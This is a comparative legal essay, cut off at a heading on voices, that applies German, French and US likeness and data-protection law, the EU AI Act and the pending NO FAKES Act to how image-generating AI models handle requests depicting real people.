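# Using German, French and US likeness law to decide when AI models may depict real people

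## The three bodies of law and what a model policy decides

Likeness law governs when someone may use another person's face, voice or identity without permission. A likeness is whatever lets others recognise a person, usually the face but sometimes the figure or the voice. Judges and legislators worked out most of these rules for painters, photographers, newspapers and advertisers, long before software could produce a convincing picture of anyone whose name a user types in. The companies that run such software now have to decide which of these pictures it will make. Likeness law is an obvious place to look for guidance, since courts have spent more than 150 years on a closely related problem. However, Germany, France and the United States give different weight to consent, news value and fame, and they differ even on what kind of right a person has in their own face.

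Suppose a user asks an image model for a realistic picture of a named politician asleep in parliament. The request involves no nudity, no product and no private home. If the picture were published and the politician sued, a German judge would start with the rule that publication requires his consent, then consider the exception that lets newspapers print pictures of politicians at work. A French judge would start with the politician's right over his own image and weigh it against the publisher's freedom of expression. An American judge would ask whether anyone had used his face to sell something. If nobody had, the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's identity, would hardly apply, and the politician would probably have to sue for defamation instead.

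### Germany: a rule, four exceptions and a counter-exception

In 1898 two photographers got into the room where Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor, lay dead, and took his picture. German law did not yet recognize a right to one's own image, so the Reichsgericht, then the country's highest court, had to use the photographers' trespass as the legal ground for destroying the photographs. The legislature created that right in the Kunsturhebergesetz (KUG), the Art Copyright Act of 9 January 1907. A copyright reform in 1965 repealed most of the act, but the sections on portraits are still in force.

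Section 22 prohibits distributing a portrait or displaying it publicly without the consent of the person in it. *Unerwünschte Bildaufnahmen* (2024), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that the section does not cover merely making a portrait, and that a deliberate breach is a crime. *Personenberichterstattung* (2026), a set of media law lecture notes from Universität Greifswald, counts drawings as well as photographs as portraits, so an AI picture of a recognisable person should qualify too.

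Section 23(1) then lists four kinds of picture that need no consent:

- portraits from the sphere of contemporary history
- pictures in which people appear only as incidental detail beside a landscape or some other place
- pictures of assemblies, processions and similar events
- portraits that nobody commissioned, if publishing them serves a higher interest of art

German courts read "contemporary history" as covering anything in which the public has a legitimate current interest. Since 2007 they have decided whether a picture qualifies by weighing its news value against the interests of the person in it, a method that German lawyers call the graduated protection concept. According to Universität Greifswald, the courts' rule of thumb is that the public's interest grows with the person's prominence and with how closely the picture shows him doing what made him prominent. A legislator asleep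 in the chamber fits this rule well, because he is visibly not working at his place of work and voters have an obvious reason to care. A newspaper could very probably print a genuine photograph of him.

Under section 23(2), the exceptions do not apply where publication would injure a legitimate interest of the person in the picture. Courts have applied this to distorting pictures, pictures taken in secret, and pictures whose meaning changed considerably when they were moved into a new context. It is unclear how much the subsection still adds, because judges now weigh the person's interests when they decide whether a picture belongs to contemporary history. According to the Greifswald notes, it is doubtful whether any room remains for a separate step.

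Generated pictures are hard to fit into this scheme. The exception for contemporary history exists to inform the public, and the public learns nothing about a politician's working habits from a picture of a nap that never happened. The picture might still be defended separately as a joke or as criticism. A German court could refuse the exception by denying that the picture has news value under section 23(1) or by finding a distortion under section 23(2). It could also rely on the general personality right instead of the KUG.

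The courts derived that right from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution: article 1(1), on human dignity, and article 2(1), on the free development of personality. A private person enforces it through section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, the general provision on wrongful damage. The right is broad and covers cases the KUG misses. The Greifswald notes mention taking a picture, as opposed to publishing it, and publishing a nude photograph whose subject nobody can recognise. The right also covers cloned speech and written portrayals, such as a chapter in a novel, because neither a voice nor a text is a portrait. It does not, however, entitle anyone to insist that others depict him only as he sees himself.

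For AI, the general personality right may matter more than the statute it backs up. A bill on criminal penalties for deepfakes, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed in its 2021–2025 term, says this right protects people "also and especially" against manipulated or artificially produced media. A deepfake is, roughly, AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles a real person and would falsely pass as authentic.

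### France: a right that judges built

The French Civil Code of 1804 was mainly concerned with property (Beverley-Smith, Ohly and Lucas-Schloetter, 2009, *French law*) and contained nothing on the protection of personality. French judges created the right to one's own image, and their first case, too, involved a deathbed.

The famous actress Rachel died at Le Cannet in January 1858, and the photographer Louis Crette took her picture the next day. According to Luminous-Lint's online entry *Rachel on her deathbed*, the artist Frédérique O'Connell then used the photograph to make a much softened drawing, which the press distributed widely. The dispute over that drawing produced the founding judgment of French image law. On 16 June 1858 a Paris court held that nobody may publish the features of a person on his deathbed without the family's express consent, "however famous this person has been",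 and called the right to object absolute.

The judges based this right on respect for the family's pain, so it belonged to the family and not to Rachel. But the court gave her fame no weight, and that attitude has lasted. The picture was an artist's rendering based on a photograph, which is closer to what an image model produces than the pictures Bismarck's photographers took.

For roughly the next century French courts had no special provision on the subject, so they used article 1382 of the Civil Code, under which anyone who causes damage through his own fault must repair it. According to Bernard, a French legal scholar, this changed in the 1960s, when privacy suits multiplied. Judges at first looked for a fault by the intruder, then stopped doing so. By 1966 the Paris Court of Appeal was declaring that each individual has a right to the secrecy of his private life. In 1970 Parliament put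 the principle into article 9 of the Civil Code, which gives everyone the right to respect for his private life. The article also lets judges order seizures and other measures to stop an intrusion on intimacy, and in urgent cases they can do so in summary proceedings, within weeks. The full text of the article, reproduced in *Commentaire de l'article 9 du Code civil*, does not contain the word "image".

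The French image right still has no statute of its own, the lawyer Alexandre Blondieau told The Connexion in *Privacy rights in France highlighted by Pelicot case against Paris Match*. Courts treat it as part of private life. Saint-Pau (1999), in *L'article 9 du code civil*, points to a judgment of 13 January 1998, after which the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, again based the image right on article 9. The handbook *Vie privée* (2026) stresses that "everyone" can invoke the article, regardless of rank, fortune or celebrity. Those factors can still affect who wins a case.

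### The European Convention, and a politician who really was asleep

A Paris court has already ruled on a case much like that of the sleeping politician. In December 2015, the day before the second round of France's regional elections, the dancer Brahim Zaibat posted a selfie from a flight between Paris and Nice. Jean-Marie Le Pen, founder of the far-right National Front, was napping with his mouth open in the seat in front of him. Zaibat's caption urged people to vote the party down. Le Pen sued for €50,000. As The Local reported in *Madonna's ex fined for this selfie with Le Pen* (2016), the court accepted that the picture was humorous and carried a political message, but still found that it breached Le Pen's right to his image. It awarded him one euro, plus €3,000 for legal fees. The judge also banned Zaibat from republishing the picture, with a penalty of €1,000 per infringement, according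 to MAW Law's *Selfie, Privacy, and Freedom of Speech Collide in France*, a lawyer's commentary on the case. This was an interim order, and Zaibat appealed.

Both sides relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Germany and France but not the United States. Article 8 protects private and family life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict either right if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. Someone who has lost in the national courts can take the state to Strasbourg and argue that its judges balanced the two rights wrongly. The Court's factsheet *Right to the protection of one's image* (2023) places control over one's image, including the right to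 refuse publication, under Article 8, and the publication of photographs under Article 10.

The same factsheet shows that the Court has corrected the two countries in opposite directions. In 2004, in a case brought by Princess Caroline von Hannover over paparazzi photographs, it found that German courts had protected her private life too little. In 2015 it found that French courts had protected Prince Albert of Monaco too much by ruling against *Paris Match* for an article and photographs about his secret son. The Court has been fairly permissive about depictions of politicians. In 2002 it dismissed a complaint by Austria's deputy prime minister about stickers that half-covered his face with that of the far-right politician Jörg Haider, because the limits of acceptable criticism are wider for a politician than for a private individual.

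France's Cour de cassation (2020), ruling on a dispute over an alleged affair between two government ministers, held that privacy and image rights have the same rank as free expression and that judges must balance them. The Le Pen order is hard to reconcile with this, because its judge reasoned that any person, whatever their reputation, may set the limits of what the press discloses about them. MAW Law cites three law professors who call that view extreme and "not viable", because it would let someone veto publication even where the public has a legitimate interest. They seem right, and the one-euro award suggests that the judge considered the injury minor.

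An older case is a better guide. In 2007 the Cour de cassation sided with François Hollande, then leader of the Socialist Party, against a magazine that had printed humorous captions under photographs of him at a market on holiday. The court allowed that protection may be narrower for people with public functions, but found that these pictures had no direct connection with his. Under that test, it matters a great deal where a politician is photographed sleeping. Sleeping on a plane is private life in a public setting, but sleeping through a debate bears directly on the job, so a genuine photograph from the chamber would stand a good chance even in France. It is harder to predict how a French court would treat an invented one, because the article 10 argument is much weaker if viewers think the picture shows a real event.

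### United States: from a flour advertisement to baseball cards

American law began with similar ideas but later diverged. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Newspapers and instantaneous photography alarmed them, and they argued that judges should recognise a right "to be let alone", which was close in spirit to what French courts were doing.

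The first big test came after a flour company put the face of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, on some 25,000 advertising prints without asking her. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her, four to three, holding that no right of privacy existed. The public was furious, and in 1903 the state legislature passed a statute against using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. That statute, with "voice" added later, is still the core of New York law. Because it was a response to Roberson's case, it was aimed at advertisers, whereas the German legislature had acted against intruders. Pictures not used for advertising or trade have therefore been largely outside the New York rule ever since.

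The next change came in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Baseball players had sold Haelan Laboratories the exclusive right to use their photographs with its gum, and a competitor, Topps, used the players' pictures as well. Topps argued that privacy is personal, so a player cannot transfer it, and that Haelan's contracts were therefore only promises by the players not to sue Haelan. A federal appeals court rejected this argument. Judge Jerome Frank held that, apart from privacy, a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He named it the right of publicity. He observed that famous people were unlikely to be hurt by publicity but would feel deprived if nobody paid them for it.

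After *Haelan*, American law had two rights where European law had one: privacy for hurt feelings, and publicity, much like property, for lost income. But New York's highest court held in 1984 that publicity exists there only as part of the privacy statute. There is no general federal right of publicity, as the law review note *Fakes and Deepfakes* (2022) explains, so protection depends on the state. New York's section 51 covers advertising and trade. California has both a statute and a judge-made right. The judge-made right covers use of someone's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", which could in principle include much more.

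The First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, limits how far all of these state rules can reach. The Supreme Court has directly considered a right of publicity claim only once, in 1977, when it let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act. The Court reasoned that people who could watch the act free on television would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair. That reasoning does not seem to apply to a picture of a politician napping, because he does not charge people to watch him sleep.

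The politician could still sue for defamation. Public officials have to prove that the defendant knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. This is usually very difficult, but it may be easier here because someone who generates a picture of an invented event knows the event never happened. The politician would also need to show that viewers took the picture as a factual claim and that it damaged his reputation.

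Ginsburg and Austin (2025), in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, call American protection against digital replicas (highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance) "at best, scanty". They find that copyright would give Taylor Swift little protection against a fake performance, since it covers neither her style nor a voice that software has imitated from scratch. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over voice and visual likeness. Ginsburg and Austin think it favours AI innovation over the people whose likenesses are at issue.

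### How far apart the three laws are

| | Germany | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | KUG sections 22 and 23, with the general personality right behind them | Article 9 of the Civil Code, as judges have extended it | State statutes and case law |
| Who holds the right | Everyone | Everyone, famous or not | Varies by state; worth most to people whose identity has a market price |
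| What triggers it | Distributing or publicly displaying a portrait without consent | Using a person's image without consent | Mainly advertising and trade |
| Main defence | Contemporary history, after weighing interests | Freedom of expression, especially in a debate of general interest | The First Amendment |

How much these differences matter is debatable. In *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image*, a student paper from a Stanford and Vienna law programme, Karabegovic (2026) concludes that for deepfakes the American and European rights serve the same purpose of protecting a person's identity from unauthorised appropriation, although European law protects more broadly on social media. This is convincing for a singer's cloned voice, where both dignity and income are at stake. It is much less convincing for the sleeping politician, who loses no income. The American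 right offers him almost nothing, while under the European rights a court would at least consider his claim.

All three laws also give the claim to the person depicted, who may not be the one most harmed. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026), an article on Denmark's plan for a copyright-style right in voice and appearance, argues that political deepfakes threaten the public more than they threaten the politician depicted. If voters are the ones who suffer from a deepfake, it is odd to make the politician's consent decisive, and he might not be the right person to decide whether to sue.

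### What a model policy decides

A model policy is the written rules, training and filters that determine which requests an AI system fulfils, alters or refuses. For the sleeping politician it has five possible responses:

- generate the picture as the user described it
- alter it, for instance by drawing a cartoon, or by inventing a legislator in place of the named one
- label it as AI-made, visibly or in the file's data
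- ask the user what the picture is for, or whether the politician agreed to it
- refuse

These do not match well with what courts do. The judge in Le Pen's case could consider the caption, the date, the platform and the age of the photograph, and she could reduce the damages to one euro. A model has only a sentence or two from the user, and the same picture might end up in a satirical column, in a school lesson about fakes, or on social media as proof of a scandal the night before a vote. Asking the user about the purpose helps only if the user answers honestly, and users planning the most harmful uses have the most reason to lie.

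Labels are the closest thing to a mild remedy that a model can offer, and they have some legal effect. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Ginsburg and Austin quote, requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter form of disclosure for evidently satirical or artistic work. The French Penal Code makes it an offence to publish a montage of someone without consent unless it is obviously a montage or the publisher discloses that it is one. But labels address deception and don't replace consent, since a labelled portrait is still a portrait under the KUG. Users can also often crop the label off.

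Whoever writes the policy also has to choose whose law to follow, since the country where a picture will appear is unknown when the model makes it. They could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but judging by the Le Pen order, that would let politicians veto a good deal of political humour. They could vary the rule by the user's location, but that fails as soon as someone posts the picture online. Or they could write a rule that borrows from all three bodies of law.

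Likeness law does not require a private company to depict anyone. The First Amendment restrains the government, not an AI developer, and a developer that refused every request involving a politician would infringe nobody's image right. This makes refusal look safer than it is, because a wrongful refusal, meaning one the chosen rule would not have required, harms cartoonists, teachers and ordinary people with a political joke to make. A politician with a grievance can sue and leave a court judgment on record, but a user whose lawful request was refused will usually just close the window, so a developer who wants to know how often this happens has to measure it.

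## Making an image versus publishing it: what the law asks of a developer

Likeness law mostly governs what people do with an image after it is made. Suppose a man asks an image model for a realistic picture of his town's mayor in handcuffs. He might laugh at it and delete it, send it to his brother, or post it in a local Facebook group as news. The developer has to decide whether the model should make the picture before he does any of these things, when nobody has yet done anything wrong under most likeness rules. This is the main obstacle to basing a model policy on likeness law.

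### Which act breaks the law

In Germany, section 22 of the KUG covers posting the picture of the mayor but not making it. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a law firm's survey of several countries, interprets the section as covering AI-generated images and expects the exceptions in section 23 to apply to deepfakes only rarely. It is less clear whether section 22 covers sending the picture to one brother, because the statute says that the display of a portrait must be public to be covered but does not explicitly say the same of distribution. It is similarly unclear whether the section covers a developer that delivers the finished picture to its user.

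The general personality right fills part of the gap. It covers taking a photograph, so a German court could extend it to generating a picture. The comparison is weak, though, because a generated picture doesn't record a real moment that the subject may have wanted to keep private. If the user deletes the file at once, it is hard to say what the mayor has lost. DLA Piper describes the right mainly as a remedy against fakes that damage someone's reputation by attributing invented statements or conduct to him, and that damage requires an audience. Germany is considering a criminal offence that would cover creating realistic forgeries without consent as well as distributing them.

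In French law, a photographer can infringe someone's image right before publishing anything, because the Cour de cassation treats the right as covering the capture, keeping, reproduction and use of a person's image. This doesn't fit AI generation neatly, since no one photographs the person. The montage offence in article 226-8 of the Penal Code is more relevant. Since 2024 it has also covered pictures and speech generated by an algorithm, and it applies once someone brings such content to the knowledge of the public or a third party. A developer that returns a picture to its user has arguably shown it to a third party, but the exception for obvious fakes should cover this because the user asked for AI output and knows the picture is fake. The offence would normally begin only when the user passes the picture to someone who doesn't know that.

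The European Court of Human Rights has come close to treating the mere existence of a picture as an injury. In 2009 it ruled against Greece in a case where a clinic's photographer had taken pictures of a newborn without the parents' consent. The pictures were never published, but the Court was troubled that the photographer kept the negatives, so the family could not control any later use. An AI company that stores generated portraits of strangers is in a slightly similar position, although the baby's pictures were real photographs.

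American state law mostly applies only after an image is made, when someone uses it. New York's law covers use for advertising or trade, and California's statute covers knowing use on or in products, or for advertising or selling. The man with a picture on his phone has done none of this. The developer's position is less clear because it charges money. If it sells subscriptions to a service that draws a film star on request, she could argue that it is using her likeness in a product. The developer would answer that it sells a general drawing tool and that the user chose her. Her argument would be much stronger if the developer advertised the service with her face.

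### User, platform or developer

Once the man posts the picture, he is the obvious defendant in all three countries. But he may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, so the mayor's lawyer will look for a company to sue.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host such as Facebook is generally not liable for a user's illegal content until it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. This rule fits a model's developer badly, because the user did not upload the picture to the model. A German case from 2013 is a better guide to how a court might treat the developer. A businessman complained that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, treated the suggestions as Google's own content, even though they reflected what other people had searched for. However, it required Google to act only once Google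 learned of a violation.

Third parties contribute even less to a generated picture than to an autocomplete suggestion, so a German court would probably have little trouble attributing the picture to the developer. It is less clear what the developer must do once the mayor complains. Blocking that one file achieves nothing, because the next user will get a slightly different picture, but a block on every picture of the mayor in handcuffs would also stop a cartoonist from generating one after a real arrest.

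In the United States, much depends on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The immunity does not extend to anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. A developer's argument that the user supplied the person and the scene, and that the model merely carried out his instructions, seems weak for pictures. The man typed perhaps eight words, and the model supplied the mayor's expression, the police officer and everything else a viewer would take as evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, where he said that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or organising what others wrote. His remark is not binding, and it is still unsettled how far the immunity covers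 generated output.

Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided in 2007 that only federal rights count. In 2021 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, decided that state rights count too, and let the television newsreader Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. A platform's liability for an advertisement can therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues.

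### Data protection law starts before publication

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers both Germany and France, can apply as soon as someone generates a picture. An identifiable person's face and voice are personal data, and DLA Piper notes that fabricating synthetic content from them can itself be "processing", which requires a legal basis. The firm considers explicit consent the only tenable basis in most deepfake cases, although legitimate interests, or a journalistic, artistic or satirical purpose, will sometimes suffice. If developers had to meet that standard for each picture, they would need the depicted person's consent, or a good reason for doing without it, before the model generated the image.

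Whether they do depends largely on who the "controller" is. The GDPR defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or jointly with others. In DLA Piper's view, the creator of a deepfake will typically be the controller, while platforms may be processors, which handle data on someone else's behalf. That leaves open how to classify the company that runs the model.

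The argument that the company is not a controller is fairly intuitive. The man chose to show the mayor in handcuffs, and only he knows what the picture is for. The company had no purpose for this particular image and did not know of the mayor until the request arrived. On this view, the company is like the maker of a word processor, who is not held responsible for the letters people write with it.

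But the company decides nearly everything else. It chose the photographs used to train the model, and it decides which names its filters block and how long its servers keep the result. It also has its own purposes, such as selling subscriptions and perhaps using requests to improve its next model. The man may be outside the GDPR while he keeps the picture private, because the regulation exempts purely personal activity. But according to recital 18, in the preamble, the regulation still covers controllers and processors that provide the means for such activity.

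The EU's Court of Justice has also read "controller" broadly. In 2014 it held that Google was a controller of the personal data in its search results, although other people had written the pages. In December 2025 it reached the same conclusion about a Romanian classifieds site, where an unknown user had posted a false advertisement presenting a woman as a sex worker. Regulators have acted against tools as well as their users. In October 2025, according to DLA Piper, Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order restricting an AI platform that people used to make nude images. The order was provisional and concerned the data of the platform's Italian users, so it is only modest evidence of how regulators would treat the data of the people pictured.

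The reply seems the better argument when the model runs on the developer's own servers, at least for joint responsibility. It is much weaker when the man has downloaded the model and runs it at home, because the developer takes no part in making the picture and could not delete it. The awkward result is that a company that keeps control of its model, and can therefore filter requests, carries more legal risk than one that gives the model away.

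The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by regulating developers directly. Article 50 requires them to mark generated output in a machine-readable way, whatever the user plans to do with it. The same article requires people who make deepfakes to disclose them, but it exempts personal, non-professional activity. The man may well qualify for that exemption even if he posts the picture.

### The NO FAKES Act of 2026

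The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would settle some of these questions for the United States. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts it as the fourth version in roughly three years. The bill would give every individual a federal property right that they could license.

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual. It must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the individual never performed or appeared. An altered version of a genuine recording or picture also qualifies if the alteration materially changes the fundamental character of the performance or appearance. A realistic picture of the mayor in handcuffs is therefore a replica, but a loose cartoon of him or a short story about his arrest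 is not.

Under the bill, making a replica would not be unlawful in itself. Liability would begin when someone makes it available to the public without authorisation. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) summarises the bill as covering those who "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica, but the bill's text is narrower. The Senate Judiciary Committee made this clearer by cutting "produced" from several exclusions that, in the May version, referred to replicas "produced or used" in certain ways. It also replaced references to unauthorised replicas with references to their unauthorised use.

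The developer's own liability comes from a separate provision on products and services. It applies to a product or service if any of the following is true:

- its primary design purpose is to make replicas of specifically identified individuals without authorisation
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that
- the company, or a partner acting with its knowledge, promotes it for that purpose

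The company must also know that its product is of this kind, or wilfully avoid knowing. Under a safe harbour, suppliers of any other tool are not liable for what users publish merely because they supplied the tool. A company that supplied an add-on file trained to produce images of one named actress would risk liability, but the supplier of a general image model would not, even if thousands of people used it to fake a mayor's arrest. An app that inserts whatever face the user uploads is a harder case, because its maker could argue that it had no "specifically identified" individual in mind.

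A developer that also runs a public gallery of its users' pictures may need the takedown system. The depicted person or a representative sends a written notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice must identify the material and state a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. The platform must then remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites built mainly around user uploads must also remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice with a notarised signature, and the platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the other side sues. Fingerprints work well against copies of one file but are of little use when a model can make a new picture of the same scene in seconds.

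The injured person could recover actual damages plus the profits from the unauthorised use, or the following fixed amounts if they are higher:

| Who is liable | For publishing a replica | For offering a prohibited product |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
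| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice would owe at least $25,000. Labelling a replica as AI-made would be no defence, whereas disclosure is enough to avoid liability under the French montage offence.

The bill would count as intellectual property law under section 230, so platforms could not use section 230 immunity against claims brought under it. But Donaldson points out that state causes of action that already existed on 2 January 2025 would survive, including those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law on voice and likeness.

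The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz did so, citing free speech (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill, H.R. 8915, when Donaldson wrote in June. As of early December 2026, the NO FAKES Act is not law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version.

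### Why publication law makes a poor refusal rule

The simplest model policy would be to refuse any picture that would be unlawful to post. A good argument for this policy is that takedowns come late, a convincing fake can do its damage in an evening, and the developer can prevent that damage with almost no burden on itself.

A developer who copies a rule from publication law treats every request as though the worst use were certain. Suppose a thousand people ask for an image of the mayor in handcuffs and ten of them post the result as news. A court would see at most those ten images, but the developer's policy applies to all thousand requests, including one from a film student who wants a storyboard.

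American courts distrust prior restraint, in which the government blocks expression in advance, more than punishment afterwards. Prior restraint and a model's refusal have the same defects. Both rest on a guess about harm that has not happened, often made without hearing from the speaker, and both keep the public from learning what was blocked.

Legally, a private company's refusal to make an image is not state censorship. A developer cannot fine or jail anyone, and a user it refuses can try another model or open a photo editor. Similarly, a newspaper that turns down a cartoon has not censored the cartoonist.

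It is less convincing when the company refuses because it fears liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, so the state would in effect be restricting lawful books too. Critics of the NO FAKES Act have a related worry. The industry group NetChoice, quoted in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), argues that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship.

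The objection is strong for platforms, since removing a picture on request is cheaper than disputing the request, but much weaker for developers of general models, because of the knowledge requirement and the safe harbour. If the bill passed, it would give such a developer very little legal reason to refuse to generate the mayor's picture.

Publication law helps a developer identify which injuries matter, but the developer must judge for itself how likely an injury is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could repair it later. If a fake picture shows a mayor being arrested, the platform can take it down and he can publicly deny the arrest. But if the user asks for something that will pass as a press photograph and mentions posting it tonight, the developer already knows about the planned publication and has no reason to wait for it before acting. Some pictures can also do harm when only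 one person sees them, such as a fake made to blackmail the person in it. A developer should refuse to make those even where the statute would apply only once the picture became public.

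## Deciding whether a real person is identifiable

Likeness law applies only if someone can tell who is depicted. If a user asks for "a mayor in handcuffs" and the face in the result matches no actual mayor, nobody's image right is involved. A model policy therefore has to start by separating requests that concern a recognisable real person from the rest. That is easy when the user types "Taylor Swift", but much harder when he uploads a photograph of a colleague or asks for a narrator who sounds like the hero of the German version of *Die Hard*.

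### Recognition by acquaintances in Germany

German courts consider a person identifiable as long as he has good reason to think others could recognise him, according to Universität Greifswald. The courts keep no closed list of identifying features and do not rank them, so a hairstyle or a way of standing can identify someone just as a face can. However, *Recht am eigenen Bild* (2020), a set of lecture slides from the Institut für Sportrecht, explains that a picture which merely calls someone to mind is not a portrait of him.

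*Keine Rechtsverletzung durch Abbildung von Personen als Beiwerk* (2021), a judgment by the Munich regional court LG München I, concerns a BMW worker who believed he had found himself in a photograph above an online article about Covid infections at the company. The photograph showed five workers, out of focus, in front of a factory gate. He told the court that colleagues, friends and family had asked him about it, and that some colleagues wanted to know whether he had informed on BMW. He asked for at least €7,000.

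The judges accepted that a blurred figure can be a portrait if the person has reason to fear that some readers could easily work out who he is. They thought the claimant would probably have had reason to fear this if he had been the man in the picture. But the photographer had taken it at a different plant, more than 100 kilometres away, and the man had no visible glasses, although the claimant wears his at work. Even if he had been the man pictured, the claim would have failed, partly because only acquaintances could have recognised him.

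If the worker's account was right, the people who knew him best all mistook a stranger for him. To apply the acquaintance test literally, a model would have to predict the reactions of people it has no information about, and those people sometimes misidentify the person depicted.

### Actors, doubles and generated faces

The Bundesgerichtshof has set a stricter test when one person plays another. IFKUR's *Kunstrechtsspiegel* (2022), a German art law magazine, reprints the court's two main judgments on such cases.

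The first, from 2021, concerned *Die Auserwählten*, a television film about sexual abuse at a boarding school, in which a former pupil was recognisable as the model for one character. The court held that the film was not a portrait of him, because viewers could see that an actor was playing the part. A performance becomes a portrait of the person played only if it creates the deceptive impression that viewers are looking at that person, as a double or a re-staged famous photograph might. The judges reasoned that an actor remains recognisable as himself and so holds the right in the image, and they would not give a second person the same right. The former pupil could still rely on the general personality right, but that claim also failed, largely because he had already told his story in public.

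The second, from 2022, concerned posters for a tribute show about the singer Tina Turner. Turner sued because they pictured the show's lead performer, who resembled her. This time the court found that the picture was a portrait of Turner. The performer's hair and pose recalled Turner's years on stage, and the posters gave Turner's name. Turner was by then much older than the woman in the picture, but viewers could have taken it for an old photograph of her. The court considered it enough that "a not insignificant part" of the audience would believe they were seeing Turner. She still lost, because artistic freedom protected the posters. Zeitzmann (2022), in *Le BGH statue sur les limites de la publicité pour un tribute-show*, adds that advertising that falsely implied Turner was taking part would have been unlawful.

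The choice between these tests matters a lot for AI pictures. If a generated face counts as a double, private people get little protection from a picture posted to the general public, since strangers can't mistake it for someone they have never seen. If it counts as a drawing, recognition by friends is enough. Treating it as a drawing seems better, because the court required deception for doubles on the ground that the actor had his own right in the image, and a generated figure has no actor behind it.

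The Turner judgment also left open whether a person is "identifiable" under the GDPR when viewers mistake a picture of someone else for one of her. The judges noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided this. If she is not identifiable, the GDPR may cover fewer generated pictures than its broad definition of personal data suggests.

### Captions in France and robots in California

French courts also ask whether anyone could identify the person, and they consider what accompanies the picture as well as the face. A caption, or an article that mentions her job and street, can identify someone whom the photograph alone would not. This test is hard to apply to a model's output, because the user can add the caption afterwards. A picture of an invented nurse asleep on duty becomes an accusation against a particular nurse once somebody posts it with her name. No filter on the image could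 catch that, and that person could do the same with a stock photograph.

American courts have gone furthest in treating people as identifiable without showing their faces. In the late 1980s Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but that the state's judge-made right of publicity protects identity however an advertiser evokes it. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

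Nobody could have thought the robot in *White v. Samsung* was Vanna White. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the court declined to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had made it unlawful merely to remind the public of a celebrity. The decision would be unworkable as a rule for image models. Any blonde game show hostess reminds somebody of White, and a model that avoided every such association could hardly draw people at all. The German rule that association is not enough is much more practical.

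Newer American legislation is narrower. California's 2024 laws define digital replicas much as the pending NO FAKES Act does, so the robot's lack of realism would be enough to exclude it. Both the California laws and the Act also require the person to be "readily identifiable". California's older general likeness statute uses the same phrase for photographs, and treats a person as readily identifiable if a viewer could reasonably determine with the naked eye that the person shown is the one complaining.

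It is less clear who has to find the person readily identifiable. The NO FAKES Act would give its right to every individual, which makes little sense unless recognition by people who know the individual can count, because the general public would recognize only famous people.

### Voices that belong to someone else

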